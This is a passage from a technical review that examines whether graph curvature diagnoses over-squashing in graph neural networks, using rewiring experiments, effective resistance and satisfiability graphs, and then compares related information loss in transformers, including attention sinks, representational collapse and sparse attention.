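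If every edge has a balanced Forman curvature of at least $k > 0$, then the spectral gap satisfies $\lambda_1 \ge k$, and therefore $h \ge k/2$. (Topping and colleagues print the inequality between $h$ and $\lambda_1/2$ in reverse, which conflicts with the Cheeger inequality.) This guarantee doesn't apply if even one edge has zero or negative curvature.

Negative curvature does not imply a bottleneck. Consider a very large random graph in which every node has 100 neighbours. It has so few triangles and four-cycles that nearly every edge has a curvature of about −1.96, the same as the bridge between two cliques of 100 nodes. The two-step influence is also about the same, roughly 0.0001. Yet this graph is almost certainly an expander, so any division into two large groups cuts a large share of the edges. Influence in this graph is weak only because each node's output is spread over nearly 10,000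 nodes two steps away.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica describe this difference as one between a topological bottleneck, which belongs to the graph, and a computational bottleneck, which is the number of messages that reach a node after a given number of layers. The expander has only a computational bottleneck. *gLSTM* (2025) adds that either kind can cause low sensitivity, but low sensitivity does not prove that either exists. Theorem 4 concerns low sensitivity over two steps, so it can't distinguish a true bridge from an edge in a well-connected graph with high degrees.

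### Why higher curvature is not simply better

Strongly positive curvature is also a danger, so one cannot safely add edges until every edge is strongly positive. Nguyen, Nong and colleagues (2023) linked the positive end of the scale to over-smoothing in *Revisiting Over-smoothing and Over-squashing Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature*. They use the version of Ollivier-Ricci curvature without idleness, which ranges from −2 to 1.

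Nguyen and colleagues start from the fact that in many networks a node sends the same message to all its neighbours. The curvature of an edge is at most the number of neighbours its two ends share, divided by the larger of their degrees. If the curvature is close to 1, the ends therefore share nearly all their neighbours, receive nearly the same messages and end up with nearly the same representation. The paper proves that the difference between the two representations after a layer is bounded by a quantity that falls to zero as the curvature approaches 1. For graphs whose nodes all have the same degree, it also bounds the differences after many layers. With the constants set to 1, that bound shrinks exponentially with the number of layers if every edge has a curvature above roughly 2/3, so it applies only to very densely connected graphs.

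Graph attention networks are an exception to the one-layer result, because two nodes can give the same message different weights. Nguyen and colleagues expect similar behaviour where those weights vary little.

For edges with very negative curvature, they count the connections between the neighbourhoods of the two endpoints, excluding arrangements in which too many connections meet at one node. The count is at most $n(\kappa+2)/2$, where *n* is the larger degree and $\kappa$ is the curvature. For the bridge between two cliques of any size, this bound is 2 and the true count is 1 (the bridge itself). The bound is therefore much tighter than the one in Theorem 4.

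They then derive a limit on influence. If every node has degree *n*, a node two steps away across the edge contributes at most

$$\frac{n(\kappa+2)+4}{2(n+1)^2}$$

of the total influence on the receiving node. With 100 neighbours per node, this ceiling falls from about 1.5% at a curvature of 1 to 0.02% at −2. The result covers only networks without non-linear functions, and again only two steps. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the link between negative curvature and over-squashing is local and depends on constraints on the graph and the network.

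Neither very low nor very high curvature is desirable, so the proposed rewiring algorithm adds edges where curvature is lowest and removes edges where it is highest. A detector that treats high average curvature as a sign of health could therefore miss representations that have become indistinguishable.

### Width, depth and effective resistance

Topping and colleagues left open how much a network's own design matters. In *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023) split the bound on influence into a factor for the model and a factor for the graph. The model factor for *m* layers is $(c_\sigma w p)^m$, where $c_\sigma$ is the steepest slope of the non-linear function, *w* is the largest weight and *p* is the width, or length of each representation. A wider network therefore has a higher bound, and in their experiments wider graph convolutional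 networks carried a label over longer distances. But width raises the bound for every pair of nodes by the same factor, so distant nodes remain at a disadvantage, and the larger model may generalise less well.

More layers generally don't help either. If the number of layers is close to the distance between two nodes, the ceiling can still fall exponentially with distance. If the number of layers is much larger, training tends to suffer from vanishing gradients, where the signal that adjusts the early layers shrinks exponentially with depth. Di Giovanni and colleagues conjecture that every graph has a distance beyond which no number of layers is enough.

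One experiment compared three kinds of graph on the task of copying a label from one node to another, with the source and target the same distance apart in each. At a distance of ten, the graph factor is about 0.026 in a ring with extra cross-links, 0.002 in a plain ring and 0.0001 in a clique attached to a path. Accuracy fell in the same order and was lowest on the clique and path. At the same distance, the same type of network could perform at chance on one kind of graph and perfectly on another, so vanishing gradients cannot be the whole explanation.

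On their account, these graphs differ in effective resistance. If every edge is a resistor of one unit, and one unit of current enters at node *u* and leaves at node *v*, the effective resistance between *u* and *v* is the voltage between them. In the six-node graph, the resistance across the bridge is 1. Between A and B it is 2/3, because current can also flow through C. Between A and Y it is 2/3 + 1 + 2/3 = 7/3. More routes and shorter routes both lower the resistance. Multiplying the resistance by twice the number of edges gives the commute time, which is the average number of steps a random walker takes to get from one node to the other and back. The commute time is about 9 for A and B and 33 for A and Y.

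Di Giovanni and colleagues measure the obstruction between two nodes by how much less sensitive they are to each other than to themselves, summed over all layers. They prove that this obstruction lies between two multiples of the effective resistance, and that, apart from a small error, the multiples don't depend on the number of layers. Unlike Theorem 4, this result bounds the obstruction from both below and above, so nodes communicate poorly when the resistance between them is high and well when it is low. The result holds on average, under the simplifying assumption that every path through the network is active with the same probability. They also prove that the obstruction between any two nodes is at most a constant divided by $h^2$, which justifies using the Cheeger constant.

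At about the same time, Black, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Oversquashing in GNNs through the Lens of Effective Resistance*, bounded the Jacobian itself for any two nodes and any number of layers *r*:

$$J_r(u,v) \le (2\alpha\beta)^r\left(\frac{d_{\max}}{d_{\min}}\,T_r - \frac{d_{\max}}{2}\,R_{u,v}\right), \qquad T_r = r+1+\frac{\mu^{r+1}}{1-\mu}.$$

Here $R_{u,v}$ is the effective resistance, $d_{\max}$ and $d_{\min}$ are the larger and smaller of the two nodes' degrees, and $\mu$ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue other than 1 of the normalised adjacency matrix, here without self-loops. The graph must not be bipartite. The upper bound falls as resistance rises, but it is very loose too. For A and Y in the six-node graph, with three layers and unit constants, it is about 29, whereas the matrix powers that the proof starts from give 0.44. The theorem is more useful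 for comparing pairs of nodes than for estimating influence.

Resistance has an advantage over curvature because it takes the whole graph into account. Black and colleagues show two edges with the same balanced Forman curvature, −6/5, but resistances of 1 and 3/5. The first edge is a bridge, while the second has longer detours around it, which the curvature formula ignores. The resistances differ even more between the expander and the cliques of 100 nodes. For two nodes two steps apart, the resistance is about 0.02 in the expander and 1.02 across the bridge, even though the curvature and the two-step influence are almost identical.

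Curvature is still relevant if resistance is the better explanation. Di Giovanni and colleagues point out that an upper bound on resistance implies a lower bound on Ollivier–Ricci curvature under some assumptions, so avoiding edges with very negative curvature also fits their theory. Recent work still builds on the resistance account. *Mitigating Over-squashing without Rewiring* (2026) takes Black and colleagues' theorem as background, and *Effective Resistance Rewiring* (2026) uses resistance as its main diagnostic, including a version for directed graphs, and curvature as a local baseline.

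There is less theory for networks that learn how much weight to give each edge. Di Giovanni and colleagues assume in their analysis that edges have equal weight, apart from an adjustment for degree. They argue that attention could reduce over-squashing by ignoring irrelevant branches, or make it worse by ignoring useful ones. On the label-copying task, the attention network they tested was slightly more robust than the others but still failed.

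## Does curvature find real bottlenecks in graph neural networks?

If edges with very negative curvature block information, adding a few edges around them should make a graph neural network more accurate. Researchers call this rewiring. The network passes messages on an altered copy of the graph, while the data and the task stay the same. Rewiring is the main practical test of whether curvature detects bottlenecks, and most retests since 2024 have found little benefit.

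### How curvature-based rewiring works

Topping and colleagues proposed a method called Stochastic Discrete Ricci Flow (SDRF), which alters the graph before training. It repeats these steps for a set number of rounds:

1. Calculate the curvature of every edge and select the most negative one.
2. List the missing edges that would create a triangle or four-cycle containing the selected edge, and calculate how much each would raise its curvature.
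3. Add one of them at random, with better odds for larger improvements. A parameter called the temperature controls how much better.
4. Optionally, remove an edge whose curvature is above a chosen threshold.

In the six-node graph of two triangles, SDRF would first select the bridge C–X, whose balanced Forman curvature is −2/3. It would then have eight candidate edges to add, such as A–X, which would create a triangle, and A–Y, which would create a four-cycle. Adding any one of the eight would raise the bridge's curvature to 0 and the graph's Cheeger constant from 1/7 to 1/4, so the method works as intended here.

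Nguyen and colleagues' rewiring method, Batch Ollivier–Ricci Flow (BORF), uses Ollivier–Ricci curvature and changes several edges per round. Lukas Fesser and Melanie Weber rewired graphs using augmented Forman curvature in 2023.

The reported gains were modest on average. Saber and Salehi-Abari (2025), in *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies*, collected published results for graph classification. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.4% with SDRF on six datasets and 1.2% with BORF on four. SDRF's gain was 8.8% on one dataset, Collab, with a standard deviation of 17.2 across network types, but its average change on the other five was about zero.

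### Do the selected edges meet the theorem's condition?

Tori and colleagues ran SDRF on 11 standard datasets, including web pages, citation networks and molecules. For every edge the algorithm selected, they checked whether the curvature was negative enough for Theorem 4 to apply, which links such edges to over-squashing. They also checked the looser condition that suffices for the proof.

| Dataset | Edges selected | Meet the published condition | Meet the looser condition |
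| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | 89 | 0% | 6.7% |
| Cornell | 126 | 0% | 11.90% |
| Wisconsin | 136 | 0% | 8.09% |
| Chameleon | 2,441 | 0.16% | 5.78% |
| Actor | 1,000 | 1.1% | 23.70% |
| Squirrel | 787 | 0% | 4.32% |
| Cora | 100 | 0% | 68.0% |
| Citeseer | 84 | 0% | 28.57% |
| Pubmed | 166 | 15.06% | 69.88% |
| MUTAG | 3,497 | 0% | 35.16% |
| PROTEINS | 50,936 | 0% | 11.67% |

Edges that failed the looser condition appeared both early and late in the rewiring, so the algorithm had not just run out of real bottlenecks to fix.

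Tori and colleagues' counts do not establish their conclusion that these datasets contain no severe bottlenecks, because an edge that fails the condition may still be a bottleneck. Failure was predictable for the molecules in MUTAG, since atoms have too few neighbours to meet the published condition. The counts do show that the theorem does not justify rewiring most of the edges that SDRF selects.

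### Does rewiring improve accuracy?

Papers on rewiring usually report the accuracy of the best settings found. Tori and colleagues instead compared whole distributions of results. On each dataset, they tried 800 random combinations of settings for the network, its training and the rewiring, and trained each combination on 100 different splits of the data. They did this without rewiring and with SDRF using each of six versions of curvature.

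No version was consistently better than leaving the graph unaltered. Among the best 10% of settings, balanced Forman curvature did not beat the unaltered graph on any of the 11 datasets, and on Cora its average accuracy was 28%, compared with 59% for the unaltered graph. Augmented Forman curvature with triangles did better than the unaltered graph on six datasets and worse on five. Its largest gain was 2 points, on Citeseer, where the standard deviation was over 6. Pubmed and Cora had the largest shares of edges meeting the looser condition, but they did not benefit more than the other datasets.

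One of the six versions reproduced the four-cycle error in Topping and colleagues' original code. For one edge of the example graph in their paper, the definition gives a curvature of 0.10 and the code gives 0.08. In the accuracy tests, the faulty version was sometimes better than the correct one and sometimes worse, so the error does not explain the lack of gains. However, curvature values calculated with the original code may be wrong wherever there are four-cycles.

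The study's low accuracies are a weakness. The random settings included learning rates above 0.5, which are very high, and even the best tenth averaged only 42% on Pubmed without rewiring. A method that helps only well-trained networks could look useless in such a comparison.

Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, largely remove this objection. They tuned each network separately for every dataset and depth, and their unrewired network reached 87.7% on Pubmed, though with a different split of the data. The table gives the best result over six depths, from 2 to 64 layers. The task is to classify nodes in the first six datasets and whole graphs in the last four.

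| Dataset | Not rewired | SDRF | BORF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 77.1 | 76.2 | 75.4 |
| Citeseer | 75.5 | 76.1 | 75.9 |
| Pubmed | 87.7 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| Roman-Empire | 41.5 | 41.6 | 40.9 |
| Photo | 86.0 | 85.8 | 82.0 |
| Computers | 77.7 | 76.1 | out of memory |
| MUTAG | 88.2 | 89.5 | 88.1 |
| Enzymes | 60.6 | 50.3 | 58.4 |
| Proteins | 66.5 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Peptides-func | 60.7 | 56.7 | 59.7 |

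(The figures are accuracies in percent, except for Peptides-func, where they are average precision.)

Proteins is an exception, because SDRF scored higher there at all six depths, usually by more than 4 points. On Enzymes, it scored about 10 points lower.

Kormann and colleagues also tested whether accuracy rises with curvature across the original and rewired versions of each dataset. For balanced Forman curvature, the slope was significantly positive on two datasets and significantly negative on two. One of the negative slopes was on Proteins, so the increase in curvature is probably not why rewiring worked there. For Ollivier–Ricci curvature, one slope was significantly positive and one significantly negative.

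Saber and Salehi-Abari tried to measure over-squashing directly. For each pair of nodes, they calculated what share of one node's total sensitivity was due to the other in a linear network. They counted the pair as over-squashed if that share fell as layers were added. By this measure, SDRF was among the weakest methods at reducing over-squashing, and its reductions barely correlated with gains in accuracy.

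But the measure is doubtful. In the six-node graph, it uses depths of three to five layers. Over that range, the share of A's sensitivity due to Y, across the bridge, rises from 2.9% to 7.1%, while the share due to B, in the same triangle as A, falls from 26% to 22%. The measure therefore classes A and B as over-squashed, but not A and Y, so a near-zero correlation with it is weak evidence about curvature.

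### A bottleneck may not matter to the task

Rewiring can fail even if curvature has found a real bottleneck, because the task may not need the information on the other side. Kormann and colleagues suspect this is common. A bottleneck usually separates two communities, and if the labels follow the communities, a node can be classified using information from its own side. They present this as an assumption that nobody has yet investigated.

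Tori and colleagues give a similar explanation for the citation networks, where most of a node's neighbours share its label (83% on average in Cora). They take this as a sign that the task does not depend on distant nodes. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica show that this doesn't always follow. If the task is to say whether each node is more than five edges from a particular node, most neighbours have the same label, but the answer still depends on distant nodes. In another of their examples, neighbours always have different labels, but a single layer can classify every node by counting its neighbours.

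Their wider argument is that the word "over-squashing" covers both topological bottlenecks (in the graph) and computational ones (too many messages), which can occur separately. They support this with small counterexamples:

- **A hub.** A node with many neighbours has to compress all their messages after just one layer, so a computational bottleneck does not require a long-range task. If the neighbours have no other edges, balanced Forman curvature is 0 on every edge and gives no warning.
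- **A grid.** There is no narrow bridge, but the number of messages grows quickly with depth. In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, sensitivity between nodes fell as layers were added.
- **A narrow link with little traffic.** Over a few layers, few messages arrive at any node, so the computational bottleneck is mild. Removing messages to relieve it could cut distant nodes off from each other entirely.

The grid is a less clear example than they suggest. Splitting it down the middle cuts 10 edges, and each half has a degree sum of 180, so its Cheeger constant is at most 1/18. That is lower than the constant for the six-node graph with its obvious bridge. Whether the grid has a topological bottleneck therefore depends on the measure, which is not the case for the hub.

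The distinction also helps explain why rewiring can do harm, since each new edge adds messages. Adding A–Y to the six-node graph raises the number of messages that reach C over two layers from 10 to 11, and the increase is much larger when an algorithm adds hundreds of edges. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica point to the opposite approach, in which a network learns which messages to discard. This approach lowered sensitivity between nodes and still improved performance, so low sensitivity is not always a fault.

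The 2025 paper that introduced gLSTM keeps "over-squashing" as a useful term for problems caused by either kind of bottleneck. *Short-Range Oversquashing* divides the problems differently, into computational bottlenecks and vanishing gradients. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica reply that the synthetic tasks in that paper also contain a topological bottleneck, which may have affected its conclusions.

### Planted bottlenecks

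The best evidence that bottlenecks can cause failure comes from synthetic tasks, where the researcher knows which information must travel and by what route. Networks failed on Alon and Yahav's trees and on Di Giovanni and colleagues' label-copying graphs, and Tori and colleagues accept that over-squashing occurs in such tasks.

These tasks are weaker evidence that curvature is the way to find the bottleneck. No edge in Alon and Yahav's binary trees has a balanced Forman curvature below −2/3, and every edge in Di Giovanni and colleagues' plain ring has curvature 0. Di Giovanni and colleagues' other graph, a clique attached to a path, suits curvature better because it has a visible narrow place.

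### Curvature and satisfiability problems

*A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers* (Skenderi, 2025) makes the strongest recent claim for curvature on a demanding task. A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem is a list of clauses about variables that can be true or false, and the aim is to choose values that satisfy every clause. In 3-SAT, each clause offers three alternatives, called literals, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The problem can be represented as a graph with a node for each clause and each literal, and an edge between each clause and the literals it contains.

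Skenderi proved that in large random problems with *k* literals per clause, balanced Forman curvature approaches 2/*k* − 2 as the number of clauses per variable grows. The limit is −4/3 for 3-SAT and −3/2 for 4-SAT. Each edge in the graph joins a clause, which has degree *k*, to a literal, whose degree keeps growing. Because the graph has no triangles and few four-cycles, the curvature of nearly every edge depends only on these two degrees.

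He then uses Theorem 4 to argue that over-squashing limits the solvers, but the published condition can't hold for 3-SAT, because it requires at least 17 neighbours at both ends of an edge and a 3-SAT clause has three. Longer clauses don't help in the limit, because the condition becomes stricter as the literals' degrees grow. The looser condition can hold, but for 3-SAT the theorem then caps influence at about 0.9, which barely restricts it.

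In experiments on random 3-SAT problems with 256 variables, as the number of clauses per variable rose from 3 to 5, average curvature fell and a graph neural network called NeuroSAT solved fewer problems. However, more clauses make a problem harder for any solver, so this association does not separate the effect of curvature from that of the extra constraints.

In another experiment, Skenderi rewired only the test problems, without retraining the solver. NeuroSAT's success rate rose from 69% to 82% on 3-SAT and from 44% to 69% on 4-SAT. But a new edge between a literal and a clause adds another way to satisfy that clause. Random values violate a three-literal clause one time in eight and a four-literal clause one time in sixteen. Skenderi acknowledges that rewiring changes the constraints, so the solver may have done better only because the problems were easier.

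He also proposed a difficulty score that combines average curvature, its variance and the number of clauses per variable. Across four datasets, the score had a correlation of 0.98 with NeuroSAT's error rate, compared with 0.32 for clauses per variable alone. The result depends on 4-SAT, which has by far the highest score and error rate. Across the other three datasets, the correlation is −0.92. Curvature does better than clauses per variable in one comparison. A dataset with the community structure of industrial problems has slightly more clauses per variable than 4-SAT, but its curvature is less negative and NeuroSAT's error rate on it is less than half as high. Giving the solvers curvature as an extra input did not consistently improve their results.

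### What a diagnostic inherits

SDRF selects the edge with the most negative curvature in any graph, whether or not the graph has a bottleneck. A detector that flags the lowest-curvature edges has the same flaw, because some edge is always lowest. It needs a reference, such as curvature values from comparable graphs on which the network is known to work.

Accuracy after rewiring is also an indirect test of whether curvature detects bottlenecks, since it depends on the task and on the side effects of the new edges. *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2026), a survey, recommends also checking changes in graph structure and in sensitivity between distant nodes. Neither Tori and colleagues nor Kormann and colleagues measured how much influence crosses the selected edges in a trained network, so their disappointing accuracy results leave open whether low curvature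 marks weak influence on real graphs. A study could settle this by comparing the influence that crosses low-curvature edges with the influence that crosses other edges whose ends have the same degrees. Without that control, curvature might predict weak influence only because it reflects degree, as it almost entirely does in the satisfiability graphs.

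## Do transformers lose information in the same way?

Transformers can lose information in ways that resemble over-squashing and over-smoothing, and researchers have measured these losses without using curvature. Anyone who proposes curvature as a warning signal for language models needs to check it against such measurements.

### Influence as a sum over paths

A language model predicts the next token from the final representation of the last token in the text. Information from an earlier token can reach that representation directly or through the tokens in between, and it can move again in every layer. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, bounded the Jacobian by a sum over all these routes:

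$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_i}\right\| \le C\,\big(\bar A^{(L)} \cdots \bar A^{(2)} \bar A^{(1)}\big)_{n,i}, \qquad \bar A^{(\ell)} = I + \frac{A^{(\ell)}}{\beta_\ell}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the input representation of token *i*, $y_n$ is the final representation of the last token, and $A^{(\ell)}$ is the attention matrix of layer $\ell$. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection, $\beta_\ell$ for the effect of normalisation, and $C$ for the remaining parts of the model. Each route takes one step per layer and contributes the product of the weights along it. The bound for graph networks has the same form, except that it uses powers of a single matrix.

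The attention matrix for "The cat sat down" shows what happens as layers are added. Suppose every layer has this matrix and gives half the weight to the residual connection. The table shows how much each token contributes to the final representation of "down":

| Token | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| cat | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
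| sat | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| down | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Over eight layers there are 120 routes from "The" to "down" but only one from "down" to itself. Barbero and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model like this one, the last token depends only on the first token as the number of layers goes to infinity.

Their bound treats the attention weights as fixed. Hankemeier and Schilling (2026), in *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention*, point out that this leaves out the queries and keys. A token can also affect the output by changing where other tokens attend, and the path sum omits that influence.

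Unlike the simplified model, trained models do not collapse onto the first token. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) compared the influence of input tokens predicted by path sums with their measured influence in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average Wasserstein distance between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.62 when they used attention alone, and 0.09 when they also estimated the strength of the residual connection separately for each layer. Abnar and Zuidema's rule, which gives attention and the residual connection fixed equal weights, did about as badly as attention alone.

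This is good evidence for path sums, but the profiles are averages over many texts, so they don't show that a path sum is accurate for any one text. For models with rotary positional encodings, a common way of marking token positions, Herasimchyk and colleagues also included the effect of the value and output weights, so the result doesn't show that raw attention is enough.

Path sums may also help explain "lost in the middle", the tendency of models to use information at the beginning or end of a long text better than information in the middle. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, studied untrained models, in which every token attends almost equally to all earlier ones. Without residual connections, the influence of a token at a fraction *x* of the text's length is proportional to

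$$\frac{1}{(L-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{L-1}$$

after *L* layers, which strongly favours the start. Residual connections add a spike at the last token. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with 2,048 tokens, the measured influence had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theory.

In Chowdhury's full formula, however, influence keeps falling until the second-last token and recovers only at the last one. That cannot explain why models make good use of whole passages near the end. Training may explain the rest. Barbero and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour recent tokens, which are often the most useful for predicting the next one. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that positional encodings can also favour recent tokens. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) also treats the problem as an imbalance in sensitivity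 that training shapes, rather than as a static summary of attention weights. Chowdhury cautions that the size of the Jacobian does not directly measure how accurately a model retrieves information.

### When different texts become indistinguishable

Barbero and colleagues also proved that two different texts can give the last token almost the same final representation, which they call representational collapse. The texts are identical except that one repeats the last token once more, for example 50 ones instead of 49. The theorem assumes that all representations stay within fixed limits and that positional information fades to zero with distance. Softmax then spreads attention over all the tokens, so one extra copy changes the average less as the text grows. The last token also starts from the same vector in both texts, so the residual connection adds no difference. The same argument applies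 in each layer, so the final difference falls below any chosen threshold once the text is long enough.

If the two texts ended in different tokens, the residual connection could keep them distinguishable. The result also depends on the assumption about positions. In a counterexample from the same paper, the attention scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 in one text and 0, 1, 0, 1 in the other. The total difference between the two sets of attention weights stays at about 0.92, out of a possible 2, however long the texts are.

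Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a very small difference can disappear in rounding. Barbero and colleagues measured this in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They compared sequences of ones that differed only by a single extra 1. At about 50 tokens, the difference between the representations was close to the limit of precision. It shrank more slowly when the digits varied. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations apart.

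They also tested Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's leading models, on two kinds of task:

- **Copying.** Asked for the last digit of a run of ones that ended in 0, Gemini began to answer 1 at a length of about 300. It did much better when the 0 came first and the question was about the first digit. Alternating ones and zeros also helped, as did a hint that the answer was not necessarily 1.
- **Counting.** Errors grew quickly with length when Gemini had to add up or count ones. Its most common answer by far was 100, which suggests that it was estimating and not counting.

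The collapse theorem does not cover the copying failure, because the final 0 is not a repeated token. Barbero and colleagues explain the failure by the path sum, in which late tokens have fewer routes to the output. But the hint helped, which would have been impossible if the 0 could not reach the answer, so the model failed at least partly because it used accessible information poorly. Both models date from 2024, and current models may fail at very different lengths or not at all.

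### Why models attend to the first token

Many attention heads direct most of their attention to the first token, often a special marker with no meaning of its own. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that these attention sinks protect models from over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes representations too similar. If a sink's value vector is small, a head that attends mostly to it adds almost nothing to the other tokens' representations.

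One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. The start marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest.

To test whether sinks limit mixing, the researchers changed "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare and tracked the effect on Gemma's representations. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker. But removing the marker may also have damaged the model, which could explain part of the wider spread. In small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with a fixed start marker, removing it raised the loss (prediction error) from 2.69 to 7.56.

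Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, where there is more mixing to control. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the texts. Sinks were almost absent at a length of 128 tokens and became common at longer lengths, while the final losses were similar. In the Llama 3.1 family, they counted the heads that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average:

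| Model | Layers | Heads | Share of heads with a strong sink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

The last figure is a share of heads, although the paper's introduction describes it as a share of attention. Both trends fit the theory, but the Llama models differ in depth, width and number of heads, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

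Less mixing doesn't fully explain attention sinks, because a token that attends only to itself doesn't mix with others either. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) compared the two patterns in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*. Under conditions they checked in trained models, a head outputs zero only if it attends to a sink. They also proved that a sink often requires smaller weights than having each token attend to itself, which may be why training favours sinks.

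Súkeník and colleagues also showed that broader attention can make tokens more distinct. For instance, a head that subtracts the average of the tokens from each one removes some of what they have in common. The outcome depends on the value and output weights, which do not appear in the attention matrix. When they measured heads in four trained models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, broader attention did increase similarity in most of them.

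Newer designs can do without sinks. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes gated attention, used in Qwen3-Next, as one way to eliminate them, and notes that the reason for the resulting gains is still unclear. A gate can reduce a head's output directly, so the head doesn't need a sink to turn it off. A curvature baseline from a model with strong sinks may therefore not apply to a gated model.

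### The runway problem

The weight on an edge can greatly understate how much one token influences another. In the example text, "down" gives "cat" a weight of only 0.1. But it gives "sat" 0.3, and "sat" gives "cat" 0.5, so the indirect route through "sat" carries 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 over two layers. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (Lee and Clark, 2026) calls all the indirect routes between two tokens their runway. A token's attention weights determine how much it takes from each earlier token, but they can't change how much those tokens have already taken from one another.

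They argue that redundant information builds up along the runway because attention cannot filter it out. If all earlier tokens have absorbed the same content, that content raises all of a token's attention scores equally, so softmax gives the same weights as before. The content is also in every value vector, so the weighted average passes it on.

Their remedy reduces attention to tokens that the runway already represents well. For a receiving token *d* and an earlier token *m*, they calculate

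$$r_{dm} = \sigma(h_{d-1} \cdot h_m), \qquad \hat a_{dm} = \frac{a_{dm}(1-r_{dm})}{\sum_k a_{dk}(1-r_{dk})},$$

where $h_{d-1}$ represents the token just before *d*, and $\sigma$ converts the product into a number between 0 and 1. If token *m* closely resembles the previous token, its attention weight is reduced. The previous token and *d* itself are exempt, with *r* set to 0. The method needs no extra parameters.

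Lee and Clark trained standard and modified models with 50 to 750 million parameters on 20 billion tokens. In one test, models with 450 million parameters, trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, had to find a five-digit number hidden in a text. At 1,280 tokens, the modified model found the number more than 60% of the time, and the standard model less than 20%. At 1,216 tokens, the standard model did worst when the number was near the middle, while the modified model had no such dip.

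These results come from texts longer than those in training, so the modification may mainly help models cope with unfamiliar lengths. At the training length, the loss improved by only about 0.02. Scores rose by 0.1 to 1.5 points on four reasoning benchmarks and fell by 0.9 on a fifth. The modified model also trained 31% more slowly. The gains don't confirm the proposed cause, because $r_{dm}$ measures resemblance to the previous token, not the influence that travelled along the runway.

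### Sparse attention as a remedy

In a long text, the small weights that softmax gives to irrelevant tokens add up. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 points above all the others. It receives 60% of the attention among 100 tokens, 13% among 1,000 and 0.15% among 100,000. A model can counter this only by widening the gap in scores as the text grows.

In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) replaced softmax with entmax, a function that gives a weight of exactly zero to tokens whose scores fall below a threshold. The threshold adjusts so that the remaining weights sum to one. In one version of entmax, the relevant token in this example would receive all the attention at any length.

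If each token attends to at most *s* others, the number of paths through *L* layers grows like $s^L$ instead of $n^L$, where *n* is the length of the text. A token's attention weights sum to one either way, so the total influence on it stays the same but comes from fewer sources. This helps only if the model keeps the relevant ones. To avoid discarding too much, Vasylenko and colleagues let each head learn how its sparsity should change with text length.

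They prove that entmax can keep the representations of some texts apart as the texts grow longer, whereas the representations would converge under softmax. In a constructed example, they stayed apart up to 128,000 tokens. On a synthetic recall task, a model with adaptive entmax trained on 64 tokens reached 95.3% accuracy at 65,000. Language models with adaptive entmax also retrieved information more accurately than those with the alternatives at eight times the training length. Part of the improvement on the synthetic tasks came from a different positional encoding, which helped every method they compared.

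Sparse attention also removes one obstacle to using curvature. A zero weight means there is no edge, so the graph has structure even when the weights are ignored.

### How attention graphs differ from the graphs in graph networks

*A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing* (Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) matches over-smoothing in graph neural networks with rank collapse in transformers, and over-squashing with the loss of information over long contexts.

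A graph network usually reuses one sparse graph in every layer, while attention graphs are dense and differ between layers and heads. In his survey of transformer failures, Lee lists another problem of graph networks, under-reaching, which occurs when there are too few layers for information to arrive. This can't happen in a transformer with full attention, because every earlier token is one step away.

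For the same reason, Topping and colleagues' bound for nodes several edges apart has no direct counterpart in a full attention graph. A weak edge in one head or layer may not matter, since information can pass through another head or layer. The theory of effective resistance does not transfer directly, because commute times require a return trip and a walker can only move towards the start of the text under the causal mask.

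Lee notes that researchers rarely calculate the Jacobian at scale because it takes too much compute, and instead use measures of the graph that are easier to compute. This is the practical reason to use curvature, but it makes the choice of comparison more important, because such a measure could detect one kind of information loss and miss another.

### Which losses could an edge measure detect?

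**Compression at the last token.** Everything the model uses to predict the next token must fit into a single vector. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) gives separate bounds for reading a text from its last token and from the average of all its tokens. The bound for the last token depends on one entry of the path product, while the bound for the average depends on a whole column. A model that summarises a text as a vector can average the tokens, but standard text generation uses the last one. Each newly generated token can attend to all the earlier ones again, so the compression is not permanent. An edge measure could detect that the last token draws on very few sources, but not that its vector is too small for the information it receives.

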